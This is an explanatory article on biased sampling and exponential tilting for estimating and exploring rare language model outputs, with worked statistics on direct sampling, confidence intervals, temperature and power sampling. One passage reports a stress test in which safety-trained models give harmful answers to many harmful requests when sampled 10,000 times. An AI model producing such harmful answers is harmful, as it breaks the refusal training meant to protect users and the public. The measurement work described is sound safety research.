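# Biased sampling for reaching the tails of language model output distributions

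## What are the tails of a language model's output distribution?

A language model is a computer program that assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a text and writes by drawing continuations at random according to those probabilities. It can therefore give different answers to the same question. Most answers are fairly similar in difficulty and tone, but the model also gives a small probability to answers far outside the usual range, and some of them will appear in enough draws. These improbable extremes are the tails of the model's output distribution.

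Biased sampling reaches the tails on purpose by drawing text from an altered distribution in which unusual outputs are common. An analyst then calculates the probabilities of those outputs under the original model, called the base model. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) applied the full method to a small model that writes children's stories, and they describe the result as the first complete application of its kind to language models. The methods come largely from statistical physics and computational chemistry, where researchers simulate molecules and need to know about configurations that an ordinary simulation almost never reaches. Others come from reliability engineering, where engineers estimate the probability of failures too rare to wait for.

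### Tokens, completions and their probabilities

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are short pieces of text such as words, parts of words, and punctuation marks. A model starts from a prompt, and the text it writes after the prompt is the completion. Dorman and colleagues used the prompt "Once upon a time, in a big forest, there lived a rhinoc" for their main experiment. It is sixteen tokens long, and it stops in the middle of "rhinoceros" because a token can end partway through a word.

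To write a completion, the model uses the prompt to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary, the fixed list of tokens it can use. The program draws one token at random according to those probabilities and appends it to the text. These two steps repeat on the lengthened text until the completion is long enough or the program draws a token that marks the end. Such models are called autoregressive because each new token depends on all the tokens before it, including those just generated.

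The probability of a whole completion follows directly. If the prompt consists of the tokens $x_1$ to $x_t$ and the completion of the tokens $x_{t+1}$ to $x_T$, then

$$p(x_{t+1},\dots,x_T \mid x_1,\dots,x_t)=\prod_{\tau=t}^{T-1} p(x_{\tau+1}\mid x_1,\dots,x_\tau),$$

where the vertical bar means "given". In words, one multiplies together the probabilities of the successive tokens, each taken at the moment of its drawing. Three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9 make a completion with probability 0.09.

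Such products shrink very quickly. If each token in a 100-token completion has a probability of 1/2, the whole completion has a probability of about 8 × 10⁻³¹. Such a completion is perfectly ordinary, so the improbability of one particular text is no sign that anything unusual has happened, just as every deal of a shuffled pack of cards is astronomically improbable. An outcome is rare in an interesting sense when a whole class of texts has a small total probability.

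Many applications adjust the model's probabilities with a setting called temperature. The program divides the model's raw token scores by the temperature before converting them into probabilities. A temperature below 1 concentrates the draws on the tokens that were already most probable, and a temperature above 1 spreads them out. At temperature 1 the division changes nothing, so completions appear with exactly the probabilities in the formula above. Dorman and colleagues sampled at temperature 1 for this reason, and a model's "output distribution" normally means the distribution at that setting. A product that runs at a lower temperature, or that discards the least probable tokens at every step, has different tails from the underlying model.

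### Observables and rare events

A language model has too many possible completions for anyone to inspect their distribution directly. With a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens, there are 10⁴⁰⁰ completions of 100 tokens. Analysts therefore pick an observable, a number computed from each completion, and study how the probability is spread over its values.

The main observable that Dorman and colleagues chose is the automated readability index, a standard measure of text difficulty that rises with the average length of the words and of the sentences. A score of 1 corresponds to a reader aged five or six and a score of 14 to a university student. Since their model had learned from simple stories for children, a completion that scores 14 counts as a failure of the model to do what its makers intended. It is a harmless failure, which was part of the attraction, because the example requires no specialist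 knowledge of dangerous material. (Readability is not a wholly academic matter either: the authors note that regulators in some countries use related measures in their rules on how firms write to customers.)

The tail of an observable's distribution is the range of values that the base model produces only with very small probability. A rare event is a set of completions whose total probability is very small, usually the set whose observable passes some threshold, such as all completions with a readability score of 14 or more. The analyst chooses both the observable and the threshold. Whether a completion is rare depends on the observable, since the same completion can be near the middle of the distribution for readability and far out in the tail for the number of repeated words.

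The second observable in the same experiments is the logarithm of the completion's own probability, which has a tail at either end. The lower tail holds the texts to which the model assigns the lowest probability. The upper tail holds the individually most probable texts, which are also rare because there are so few of them. For example, if a coin that lands heads 60% of the time is tossed 100 times, the most probable sequence is 100 heads. It is roughly ten million times as probable as any particular sequence with 60 heads and 40 tails. But there are more than 10²⁸ sequences with 60 heads and only one with 100, so in practice the tosses give around 60 heads and the all-heads sequence never appears. Language models behave similarly over long completions, so sampling produces typical texts rather than the most probable ones.

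Some properties are binary, such as whether a completion contains a certain password. We can still treat such a property as an observable, with value 1 if it is present and 0 if not, but if the property is rare, the value will be 0 for nearly every completion sampled. This matters for methods that approach a tail gradually. If the target is a readability score of 14, such a method can make use of the fact that a story scoring 9 is closer than one scoring 4. But the password observable is 0 for every story without the password, so the method can't use it to tell which of those stories are closer to containing it.

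Dorman and colleagues regard this as a major practical consideration and address it by constructing a proxy, a smoothly varying number that correlates well with the property of interest. An expert might design the proxy by hand, or it might come from a reward model, which is a second model trained to score text in line with human preferences. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) start with a score of this sort from a learned evaluator, where higher values indicate more of the unwanted behaviour. They define the rare event as any output scoring at or above a threshold, so the score also measures how close other outputs are to the event. The results then describe the score, which may not track the behaviour well. An evaluator that responds mainly to swearing would give a politely worded threat a middling score, and even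 careful sampling from the tail of that score would miss the threat.

### One prompt or many

A user may see a rare output for two reasons, which call for different remedies. The prompt may be ordinary, but random sampling happens to produce an unlikely response. Or the prompt may be so strange that hardly anyone would type it, but the model responds to it in the same bad way nearly every time.

Suppose a model produces some harmful instruction in one out of a million conversations. Every prompt might carry the same one-in-a-million risk. In that case, the prompt can't be used to predict the harmful output, and a user who gets it and tries again will almost certainly get something else. The overall rate would be the same if one prompt in a million always triggered the output. A filter on prompts might then stop it, but anyone who found the prompt could reproduce the output at will. Real models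 presumably mix the two, with some prompts raising the risk a great deal and most raising it hardly at all.

Biased sampling in its basic form deals with the first situation. Dorman and colleagues, and later Liu and colleagues, fix the prompt and ask how probability is spread over its completions. This makes the problem well defined, because the model determines every probability in the formula once the prompt is fixed, while the probabilities of the prompts themselves depend on what people type. A result for one prompt therefore does not carry over to another without further argument. Other methods search or extrapolate across prompts.

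### Estimating and exploring

People who study rare events want to know how probable the events are and what they look like. Dorman and colleagues call the first aim estimation and the second exploration.

Estimation gives a number and some indication of its error. Statisticians have long estimated the accident rate of commercial aircraft and the frequency of faults in mass production, and a developer deciding whether a model is fit for release needs a similar estimate. The goal of exploration is to collect texts. A developer who has a few thousand examples of a failure can look for what the examples have in common or use them to build and test a filter. Dorman and colleagues suggest that one might deliberately generate dangerous completions for that purpose in safety work.

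An analyst can collect many failures without learning how often the base model produces them, or have a well-founded estimate of that rate, such as one in ten million, without learning what the failing texts contain. For example, if the analyst distorts the sampling so that half of all draws are failures, the collection will be large, but the rate of one half reflects the distortion and can't yet be used to estimate the base model's failure rate. The two aims also need different samples. Plenty of examples from any source may be enough to build a filter, while a claim about what the model's failures are *usually* like needs examples in roughly the proportions in which the base model would produce them. Biased sampling is appealing largely because a single set of samples might serve both aims.

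### Why small probabilities matter

Improbable outputs are worth studying because people use language models so often. OpenAI (2025) reported in July that users sent its chatbot, ChatGPT, more than 2.5 billion messages a day. If one reply in a million has some property, about 2,500 replies a day have it at that volume. Liu and colleagues open their argument with the same figures.

The count has since grown to more than three billion messages a day, according to Slashdot's *ChatGPT Nears 700 Million Weekly Users, Up 4x From Last Year*, which quotes a CNBC report of August 2025. At that volume, a one-in-a-million output occurs about 3,000 times a day, a one-in-a-billion output about three times a day, and a one-in-a-trillion output about once a year. The company's later figures are for users rather than messages. Kantrowitz's November 2026 interview, in *OpenAI*, gives 1.2 billion weekly users,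 up from 700 million in August 2025. If each of them sent as many messages as users did then, the daily total would be around five billion, though this is an extrapolation, not a published count.

At its developer conference in May 2026, Google said it was processing over 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month (Google, *I/O 2026*, 2026). *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the part of this traffic coming through programming interfaces rose from roughly 19 billion tokens a minute in May to nearly 32 billion by late October. These counts include text that the models only read, so we can't reliably convert them into a number of completions. But if only one token in a hundred were newly written and completions averaged a thousand tokens, the May total would still come to about a billion completions a day.

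The way developers refine models gives one reason to expect failures in the tails. Dorman and colleagues observe that many freshly trained models produce undesirable outputs quite frequently, and that developers then make these outputs improbable through further training and safeguards. This pushes failures toward the tail but, as Liu and colleagues add, cannot guarantee to remove them all. The better it works, the harder the remaining failures are to find by ordinary sampling.

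A rate of one in a million *per message* is an average over everything that users type, so a probability measured for one fixed prompt is not a direct substitute. Companies also run their models at settings other than temperature 1 and put filters between the model and the user, which changes the rate. Nor does the rate measure harm, since 3,000 oddly difficult bedtime stories a day would harm nobody, but a single usable recipe for a weapon might. Even with these limitations, ordinary testing would probably miss a one-in-a-million output, because 10,000 ordinarily sampled completions have only about a 1% chance of containing one.

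## Why does direct sampling leave the tails empty?

Direct sampling means drawing completions independently from the base model and counting how many have the property of interest. Each completion is a separate trial with the same small probability $p$ of success, so the number of successes, or hits, among $N$ completions follows the binomial distribution. On average there are $Np$ hits, and the chance of getting none at all is

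$$(1-p)^N \approx e^{-Np},$$

where the approximation is very good for small $p$.

Dorman and colleagues drew about 4.1 million completions directly from their story-writing model. For an event with a probability of 10⁻⁷, a run of that size has 0.41 expected hits. The estimate is hits divided by samples, so it is zero if there are no hits (a 66% chance) and about 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ if there is exactly one (a 27% chance). More hits give even higher estimates, so no run of this size can give an estimate close to the true probability. The method has no statistical bias, because its estimates would average out correctly over many runs, but this doesn't help an analyst who can do only one run.

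### How many samples would be enough?

The number of hits varies from run to run with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{Np(1-p)}$. Dividing this by the expected number of hits gives the relative standard error, which is the typical size of the error as a fraction of the quantity itself:

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{Np}} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{Np}}.$$

Precision therefore depends almost entirely on the expected number of hits. An analyst needs about 100 hits for a relative standard error of 10% and 400 for 5%, however rare the event is. Each hit takes $1/p$ samples on average, so 10% precision takes a billion samples at $p$ = 10⁻⁷ and 10¹¹ at $p$ = 10⁻⁹. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) gives the same figure of 10¹¹. At 100 tokens per completion, 10¹¹ samples come to ten trillion tokens, about 24,000 times as many as the direct run on the story-writing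 model.

In *PosteriorBench*, the largest direct-sampling effort among recent studies, Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) drew 50 million responses to each of 20 prompts, a billion in all. They wanted genuine examples of rare behaviours against which to compare faster methods, so they checked every response for seven behaviours, such as containing a profane word or a Chinese character. They chose 50 million so that an event with a probability of 10⁻⁵ would still produce about 500 hits, enough for a relative standard error below 5%. To limit the computation, they used a small model and stopped each response at 50 tokens. Even with this many samples, 32 of the 140 combinations of prompt and behaviour produced fewer than 500 hits.

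Less demanding accuracy standards reduce the number of samples needed, though not by much. Liu and colleagues estimated that an event of probability 10⁻⁵ requires about a million samples, which yields about ten hits and a relative standard error of 32%. Yang and colleagues asked only that 95% of repeated estimates fall within a factor of ten of the truth, and they counted an estimate of zero as a complete failure. For a group of events with probabilities between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷, direct sampling still needed about 90 million completions on average. Their sample counts for direct sampling are all close to $3/p$ for an event of probability $p$, and nearly all of those samples are needed just to see the event once. With $3/p$ samples, the expected number of hits is three, so under the binomial distribution the chance of none is about $e^{-3}$, or 5%, and a run with even one hit gives an estimate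 within a factor of ten.

### What an empty bin shows

A histogram of an observable divides its range into bins and counts the completions in each. In the tails of a direct histogram, most bins are empty. An empty bin puts an upper limit on the bin's probability $p$, but does not show that $p$ is zero. If $p$ were larger than about $3/N$, a run of $N$ samples would miss the bin entirely less than 5% of the time. An analyst who sees no hits can therefore say with 95% confidence that $p$ is below $3/N$, which statisticians call the rule of three.

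For 4.1 million samples, the bound $3/N$ is about 7 × 10⁻⁷. At three billion messages a day, an event with a probability just below the bound would occur roughly 2,000 times a day if every message carried the same risk. The empty bin is equally compatible with a probability of 10⁻⁸, a probability of 10⁻³⁰, and an event that the model can't produce. It does rule out anything more frequent than the bound, which may be all that a developer needs for a minor fault. The bound also applies to the total probability of all values above the highest one sampled, because every bin there is empty.

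Ordinary safety tests use far fewer samples and give much weaker bounds. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to five models trained to refuse such requests. They first took a single answer to each request, always choosing the most probable next token, and then drew 10,000 answers per request at temperature 1. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests in the single-answer test, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them when sampled 10,000 times. Qwen2.5-7B also started at 1.6% but rose to only 63.9%, so the single-answer test missed a difference between the two models. For each of the 26% of requests where Llama-3.1-8B never gave a harmful answer, the upper bound on the rate of harmful answers is still 3 in 10,000 by the rule of three.

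These percentages depend on an automated judge, another model that scored each answer for harm. With so many answers per request, a judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would mark about 63% of the requests even if every answer were harmless. The judge's error rate was probably lower than that, at least on some models' answers, since it flagged only 17.9% of the requests for Olmo-3-7B. But as an event becomes rarer, even occasional false flags can outnumber the real cases, and drawing more samples doesn't remove them.

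### Confidence intervals for small counts

A confidence interval gives a range of plausible values for $p$. The simplest textbook version, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, fails in the tail because the standard error is calculated from the estimate itself. With no hits, the estimate and the standard error are both zero, so the interval contains only zero, as if we were certain the event is impossible.

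The Wilson interval avoids this by testing each candidate value of $p$. It keeps those for which the observed count lies within 1.96 standard errors of the expected count, using the standard error that the candidate value implies. The Clopper–Pearson interval does the test with exact binomial probabilities, and rejects a value of $p$ only if a count at least as extreme in the same direction would have had a chance below 2.5%. For rare events and large samples, both intervals depend only on the number of hits and scale with $1/N$:

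| Hits in $N$ samples | Wilson, 95% | Clopper–Pearson, 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 3.8/$N$ | 0 to 3.7/$N$ |
| 1 | 0.18/$N$ to 5.7/$N$ | 0.03/$N$ to 5.6/$N$ |
| 10 | 5.4/$N$ to 18.4/$N$ | 4.8/$N$ to 18.4/$N$ |
| 100 | 82/$N$ to 122/$N$ | 81/$N$ to 122/$N$ |

(With no hits the upper limits exceed $3/N$. The rule of three spends its whole 5% chance of error on the upper side, whereas the Clopper–Pearson interval allows only 2.5% on each.)

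A 95% Clopper–Pearson interval contains the true value at least 95% of the time, whatever that value is, but is often wider than necessary. A 95% Wilson interval contains the true value close to 95% of the time on average, but can do so less often for particular values. For instance, when the expected number of hits is just below 0.18, any hit produces an interval entirely above the true value, and coverage falls to about 84%. Dorman and colleagues used 96% Wilson intervals for their direct histograms, and they warn that the coverage of intervals in the tails needs careful interpretation.

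An interval's width can also mislead. With one hit in 4.1 million samples, the Wilson interval runs from about 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 1.4 × 10⁻⁶. A width of little more than one millionth would be very precise for a probability near one half. But here it means the event could happen anywhere from once in 23 million completions to once in 720,000, a factor of 32. The useful measure is the width divided by the estimate, as McGrath and Burke argued in 2024. Dorman and colleagues adopt it, but an empty bin has an estimate of zero, so the ratio is undefined. For those bins, they use either half the height of the smallest occupied bin or the height from their own biased sampling as the estimate. The second choice is a reasonable best guess, but it relies on the method being tested.

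### Where the samples go

Direct sampling draws outputs in proportion to their probability, so most samples fall in regions that the analyst already knows well. Out of 4.1 million samples, a bin with a probability of 0.1 receives about 410,000, which gives a relative standard error of about 0.15%. A bin with a probability of 10⁻⁴ receives about 410, for an error of about 5%, and one with a probability of 10⁻⁶ receives about four, for an error of about 50%. Doubling the number of samples would reduce the first error to about 0.10%, which is more precision than needed, and a bin with a probability of 10⁻⁷ would still receive less than one sample on average.

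Longer runs also reach only a little further into the tails. If an observable followed a normal distribution, the largest of 4.1 million samples would typically lie about five standard deviations above the mean, and a run ten times as long would add less than half a standard deviation. Dorman and colleagues found that their observables were far from normal, so these distances would differ in practice. But for a distribution of any shape, reaching values that are ten times rarer takes ten times as many samples.

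The problem also affects tests that vary the prompt. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) point out that as the threshold for severe behaviour rises, the expected number of samples that cross it falls in proportion to the probability of crossing it. They add that OpenAI's deployment simulation, which estimates how often a model misbehaves in realistic conversations, loses resolution for sufficiently rare events for the same reason.

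Direct sampling has advantages for events common enough to appear in the samples. It needs no tuning, its samples are independent, and analysts can reuse them for other questions, as Xun and colleagues did when they checked the same billion responses for seven behaviours. Direct samples can also give precise estimates for some rare events. Yang and colleagues needed reliable probabilities that a given token appears somewhere in a text. Instead of counting the texts in which the token appeared, they added up the probability that the model gave it at each position until its first appearance. Every text then contributes a small positive number, whether or not the token appears. For their rarest events in 50-token texts, this gave relative standard errors of about 0.7%, at probabilities where counting would have needed billions of samples to find a few hits. The method only works when analysts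 can read the event's probability directly from the model's next-token probabilities, which they can't do for a readability score because it depends on the whole text.

### Would a higher temperature help?

Raising the sampling temperature is an obvious remedy because it makes improbable tokens more common. There seems to be no published test of it as a way of measuring rare outputs, so the arguments against it come from the mathematics and from results on related problems.

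At temperature $t$, the program in effect raises each next-token probability to the power $1/t$ and rescales the results to add up to one. *Improving Diversity in Language Models* (2025) notes that the distribution approaches uniform as $t$ grows. The change applies to every token and depends only on the tokens' probabilities, not on readability or any other observable. At high temperatures, a model will produce unusual texts, but most of them will be unusual because they are disordered. *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025) reports that a model asked to choose between products at given prices gave erratic and nonsensical answers above a temperature of 1.8, though the exact point presumably differs between models.

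Raising the temperature may even make the texts of interest rarer. Many of the hardest-to-read stories that Dorman and colleagues found were highly repetitive, and the model gave them a *high* probability, which a higher temperature reduces. The method is better suited to the lower tail of the log-probability, where the target is improbable texts. It is imperfect even there, because adjusting each token's probability separately is not the same as adjusting the probability of the whole text. *Power-SMC* (2026) makes this point about lowering the temperature, and it applies equally to raising it.

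Undoing the distortion caused by a raised sampling temperature is also difficult. Each completion needs an importance weight, which is its probability under the base model divided by its probability at the raised temperature. Yang and colleagues explain that this weight is a product of one ratio for every token, so small mismatches build up over a long text.

Suppose every choice is between a token with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1. At a temperature of 2, the probabilities become 0.75 and 0.25, so the ratios of base to heated probability are 1.2 for the common token and 0.4 for the uncommon one. These ratios are multiplied across the whole text. A typical heated text of 100 tokens contains about 25 uncommon ones and has a weight of roughly 1/10,000. A text with ten uncommon tokens, which is typical of the base model, has a weight of about 1,400, so a few such texts dominate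 any weighted average. By the usual measure of effective sample size, it would take over 80,000 heated completions to match one direct completion for estimating the base model's ordinary averages.

Heat can still help with some rare events. In the same example, the base model writes a text with 25 or more uncommon tokens about 13 times in a million, while the heated model does so about half the time, and the weights of those texts are all small. Heat works here because the event is itself a kind of disorder. If an event had little to do with disorder, the texts containing it would have widely varying weights, and a handful of them would determine the estimate.

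*Sharpen Without Search* (2026) reports a collapse of this kind. Its aim was different, to make a model favour its more probable texts, but the sampling distribution was again flatter than the target. Over blocks of 64 tokens, the logarithms of the weights had a spread of about 37, a factor of more than 10¹⁵ in the weights themselves. One of 16 candidate texts held practically all the weight, so the effective sample size fell to one. The program raised no error and its log showed nothing unusual.

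A milder temperature makes the weights vary less but adds far fewer uncommon tokens. At a temperature of 1.2, about three heated completions match one direct completion in the two-token example, but the average number of uncommon tokens per hundred rises only from 10 to 14.

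## What does tilting do to the distribution?

Raising the temperature changes every token's probability without regard to the observable. Tilting changes the probability of each whole completion by a factor that depends only on its value of the observable, φ. It multiplies the base model's probability $p(x)$ for a completion $x$ by $e^{-\lambda\varphi(x)}$ and then divides by a constant so that the probabilities add up to one:

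$$p_\lambda(x)=\frac{e^{-\lambda\varphi(x)}\,p(x)}{Z(\lambda)},\qquad Z(\lambda)=\sum_x e^{-\lambda\varphi(x)}\,p(x).$$

When the tilt parameter λ is 0, the factor is 1 for every completion, so the tilted distribution is the base distribution. A negative λ favours high values of φ and a positive λ favours low ones. In the slides for their conference talk, Dorman and colleagues show the distribution moving as λ goes from 0 to −1. If φ is a readability score and λ = −1, tilting multiplies the probability of a story scoring 14, relative to one scoring 4, by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. The tilted distribution gives nonzero probability to exactly the same texts as the base distribution.

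The constant $Z(\lambda)$ is the normaliser, or partition function in physics. It equals the average of $e^{-\lambda\varphi}$ over the base model's completions. Nobody can compute it exactly for a real model, because the sum has a term for every possible text. But it cancels when we compare two completions:

$$\frac{p_\lambda(x)}{p_\lambda(y)}=e^{-\lambda(\varphi(x)-\varphi(y))}\,\frac{p(x)}{p(y)}.$$

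A program can compute the right-hand side from the two texts alone, so a Markov chain can sample from the tilted distribution without knowing $Z(\lambda)$.

### How far the observable moves

Although $Z(\lambda)$ is hard to compute, its logarithm describes exactly how the observable responds to the tilt. Differentiating once gives

$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\log Z(\lambda)=\frac{\sum_x -\varphi(x)\,e^{-\lambda\varphi(x)}\,p(x)}{Z(\lambda)}=-\langle\varphi\rangle_\lambda,$$

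where $\langle\varphi\rangle_\lambda$ is the mean of φ under the tilted distribution. Differentiating again gives

$$\frac{d^2}{d\lambda^2}\log Z(\lambda)=\langle\varphi^2\rangle_\lambda-\langle\varphi\rangle_\lambda^2,$$

which is the variance of φ under the same distribution. Statisticians know the function as the cumulant generating function, usually written with $t=-\lambda$, and *Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization* (2020) describes its connection with exponential tilting.

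Because a variance can't be negative, lowering λ can only raise the mean of φ. The variance also determines how fast the mean moves, so the same change in λ moves it further when the tilted distribution is wide than when it is narrow.

In the second case, the mean can be misleading. Suppose nearly all completions have φ = 5, one in a million has φ = 15, and none lie in between. At λ = −1.2, the rare group has about 14% of the tilted probability and the mean is 6.4. At λ = −1.6, the rare group has 90% and the mean is 14. Between these settings the mean passes through 10, although no completion has a score near 10. The mean alone therefore does not show whether a tilt has produced intermediate texts or a mixture of two extremes, but a large variance suggests a mixture.

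### Why multiply by an exponential?

Many other distortions would make high scores more common. Dorman and colleagues explain their choice by saying that they want the distribution closest to the model that has rare values of φ. "Closest" has a precise meaning here, which depends on the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a distribution $q$ and the base distribution $p$, it is

$$D(q\,\|\,p)=\sum_x q(x)\log\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}.$$

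This is the average, over draws from $q$, of the logarithm of how much more probable $q$ makes each text than $p$ does. It is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. (It isn't a distance in the ordinary sense, since swapping $q$ and $p$ usually changes the value.)

Now take any distribution $q$ under which φ has a mean of $m$, and choose λ so that the tilted distribution has the same mean. Substituting the definition of $p_\lambda$ gives

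$$D(q\,\|\,p)=D(q\,\|\,p_\lambda)-\lambda m-\log Z(\lambda).$$

The last two terms are the same for every $q$ with average score $m$. The first term is zero when $q$ is the tilted distribution and positive for any other choice. So among all the distributions that raise the average score to $m$, the tilted distribution departs least from the base model.

This result is much older than language models. Iyer, Mandal and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental limits for weighted empirical approximations of tilted distributions*, trace one use of it to finance. Black and Litterman wanted to adjust a model of asset returns to agree with experts' views while changing it as little as possible. Minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence under such constraints again gives an exponential tilt.

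Tilting also preserves the relative probabilities of completions with the same φ, because it multiplies their probabilities by the same factor. Among stories scoring 12, one that is three times as probable as another under the base model is still three times as probable after tilting. This second property matters more to someone who wants to read the rare texts, because it means that tilted samples with a given score show what the base model's own texts with that score look like. An arbitrary method of producing difficult stories, such as asking another model to write some, doesn't guarantee this.

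The guarantee does not hold for a range of scores. Among stories scoring 12 or more, a negative λ gives the 14s extra weight relative to the 12s, so an analyst who wants the typical story in that range has to correct for the tilt first.

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) shows that the optimum is also a tilted distribution when reinforcement learning rewards a model for certain outputs and penalises its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model. The reward divided by β replaces −λφ in this tilt, where β is the weight on the penalty, as in the objective that *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out.

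### One hundred independent tokens

We can compute all these quantities for a toy model in which a completion has 100 tokens, each independently a "rare word" with probability 0.01. Let φ be the number of rare words in a completion. The base model averages one rare word per completion. The chance of ten or more is about 7.6 × 10⁻⁸, so direct sampling would need about 13 million completions on average to produce one such completion.

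If $e^{-\lambda}=11$ (λ ≈ −2.4), the tilt multiplies a completion's probability by 11 for every rare word in it. Because the tokens are independent and φ is a sum over tokens, we can apply the factor to each token separately. A rare word gets weight 0.01 × 11 = 0.11, and any other token keeps its weight of 0.99. These add up to 1.10, and dividing by that total gives probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9. The normaliser for the whole text is $1.1^{100}$, or about 13,800.

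The tilted model therefore also has independent tokens, each a rare word with probability 0.1. Its mean count is 10, and the chance of ten or more rare words in a completion is about 0.55, up from 1 in 13 million. The derivative formulas give the same mean and variance. Here $\log Z(\lambda)=100\log(0.99+0.01e^{-\lambda})$ has slope −10 at this tilt, which is minus the mean count, and curvature 9, which is the variance.

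Other tilts give the following results, where the divergence is $D(p_\lambda\,\|\,p)$ in natural logarithms:

| λ | Chance that a token is a rare word | Mean count | Standard deviation | Chance of ten or more | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 1 | 1.0 | 7.6 × 10⁻⁸ | 0 |
| −0.70 | 0.02 | 2 | 1.4 | 3.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.4 |
| −1.65 | 0.05 | 5 | 2.2 | 0.028 | 4.1 |
| −2.40 | 0.10 | 10 | 3.0 | 0.55 | 14.4 |
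| −3.21 | 0.20 | 20 | 4.0 | 0.998 | 42.9 |

With the strongest tilt in the table, almost every completion has ten or more rare words, but the average is 20 and only about one completion in 300 has exactly ten. That makes this tilt a poor choice for studying completions with about ten rare words. Each tilt samples only a limited range of the observable's values well, so covering a whole tail takes several tilts.

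A completion with exactly ten rare words can have them in any of about 17 trillion arrangements. These arrangements are equally probable under the base model and remain so after tilting, but the balance between different counts changes. Of the base model's completions with ten or more rare words, 92% have exactly ten. At λ = −2.40, only 24% do, because the tilt also makes completions with 12 or 15 rare words common. A reader who treated the tilted completions as typical of the base model would think its rare-word failures were more extreme than they are.

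Real language models lack the independence that made this example easy. Each token changes the probabilities of all later ones, and an observable such as readability depends on the whole text. To tilt such a model one token at a time, we would have to multiply each token's probability by the average of $e^{-\lambda\varphi}$ over all possible continuations of the text after it. That average is as hard to compute as the normaliser.

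### Tilting by log-probability

When φ is the logarithm of the completion's own probability, the tilt takes a simple form:

$$p_\lambda(x)\propto e^{-\lambda\log p(x)}\,p(x)=p(x)^{1-\lambda}.$$

The tilted distribution is the base distribution raised to a power and renormalised. At λ = −3 the power is 4, so a completion that was twice as probable as another becomes 16 times as probable. At λ = 1 the power is zero, so every possible completion has the same probability. Above λ = 1, the completions that were least probable become the most probable.

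The formula resembles temperature, but temperature applies the power to one token at a time and rescales before each draw, while the power distribution applies it to the probability of the whole text and rescales only at the end. The two give the same result if tokens are independent, as in the toy model, but can differ sharply otherwise.

*Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) proves the difference and illustrates it with two-token texts. A similar example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.4 or B with probability 0.6. Only one second token can follow A, while three equally likely ones can follow B. The text beginning with A then has probability 0.4, and each of the three beginning with B has probability 0.2.

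Squaring the probabilities of whole texts gives 0.16 for the A text and 0.04 for each of the others. After rescaling, the A text has a probability of 57%. At a temperature of 1/2, the program squares the probabilities of the first token instead, getting 0.16 for A and 0.36 for B, so it picks A only 31% of the time. Token-by-token temperature makes the most probable text less probable than it was in the base model, because it squares B's total probability before that probability is split among three texts.

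Karan and Du wanted to sample from the power distribution because they thought a model's most probable answers to mathematical and programming questions would tend to be its best. They used a power of 4, which corresponds to λ = −3, and generated each answer in blocks of 192 tokens. The base model first writes a block at a temperature of 1/4. The program then picks a random position in the text so far, including earlier blocks, and has the model rewrite everything after it. It accepts or rejects the new version by a rule that compares the two versions' probabilities, raised to the fourth power, and corrects for how likely the model was to propose each. After ten proposed edits, the model adds another block and the process repeats.

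On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, a seven-billion-parameter mathematics model solved 49.6% with ordinary sampling, 69.0% at low temperature and 74.8% with power sampling. Lowering the temperature therefore achieved most of the gain, and power sampling added about six points. Reinforcement learning raised the same model to 78.5%. Power sampling was estimated to generate nearly nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

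These results don't establish that the answers followed the power distribution. Accuracy stopped improving after about ten edits per block, but accuracy can level off before the distribution does. Not every later test found a gain. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) ran the same procedure, again with a power of 4, on a smaller general model and problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. On 90 problems from 2022 to 2024, the procedure solved 10.0%, the same as standard sampling at a temperature of 0.6. On 30 problems from 2025, it solved 13.75% against 9.58% for standard sampling, but always taking the most probable next token did about as well, at 13.33%. Across the AIME problems, the share of answers that ended in repetition rose from 6.7% to 13.1%.

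Log-probability is only a proxy for correctness, so a text in its upper tail need not be a good answer.

To avoid the repeated rewriting, *Scalable Power Sampling* approximates the power distribution token by token. It multiplies each token's low-temperature probability by a factor for the quality of the continuations that token leads to. The paper reports a more than tenfold reduction in delay compared with the Markov chain method. In the two-token example, the factor would be larger for A than for B, which would restore the preference for A that plain temperature loses.

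### Why not reweight ordinary samples?

Since the tilt only multiplies probabilities, a mild tilt doesn't require new samples. An analyst with four million ordinary completions can give each one a weight of $e^{-\lambda\varphi}$, divide by the total weight, and treat the weighted collection as a sample from the tilted distribution. This fails for strong tilts, because weights can only redistribute probability among the completions already drawn.

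In the 100-token example, a run of 4.1 million ordinary completions has a 73% chance of containing none with ten or more rare words. The weighted collection would then give such completions a probability of zero, although their true probability under the tilt at λ = −2.40 is 0.55. A run that happened to include one or two of them would still miss much of the tilted distribution. The tilted model writes 15 or more rare words about 7% of the time, but ordinary sampling would take about nine trillion completions on average to produce one such text.

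Iyer and colleagues, whose work appeared at the AISTATS conference in 2026, ask how strongly one can tilt a sample of size $n$ before it stops resembling the true tilted distribution. Their analysis rests on a single quantity,

$$M=\frac{\langle e^{-2\lambda\varphi}\rangle}{\langle e^{-\lambda\varphi}\rangle^2}=\frac{Z(2\lambda)}{Z(\lambda)^2},$$

where the averages are over the base distribution. It equals 1 when all the weights are the same and grows as they become more unequal. They measure error by the largest gap between the true and estimated cumulative distributions. For a fixed tilt and a continuous quantity, that gap is typically proportional to $\sqrt{M/n}$, so the estimate is reliable once $n$ is much larger than $M$.

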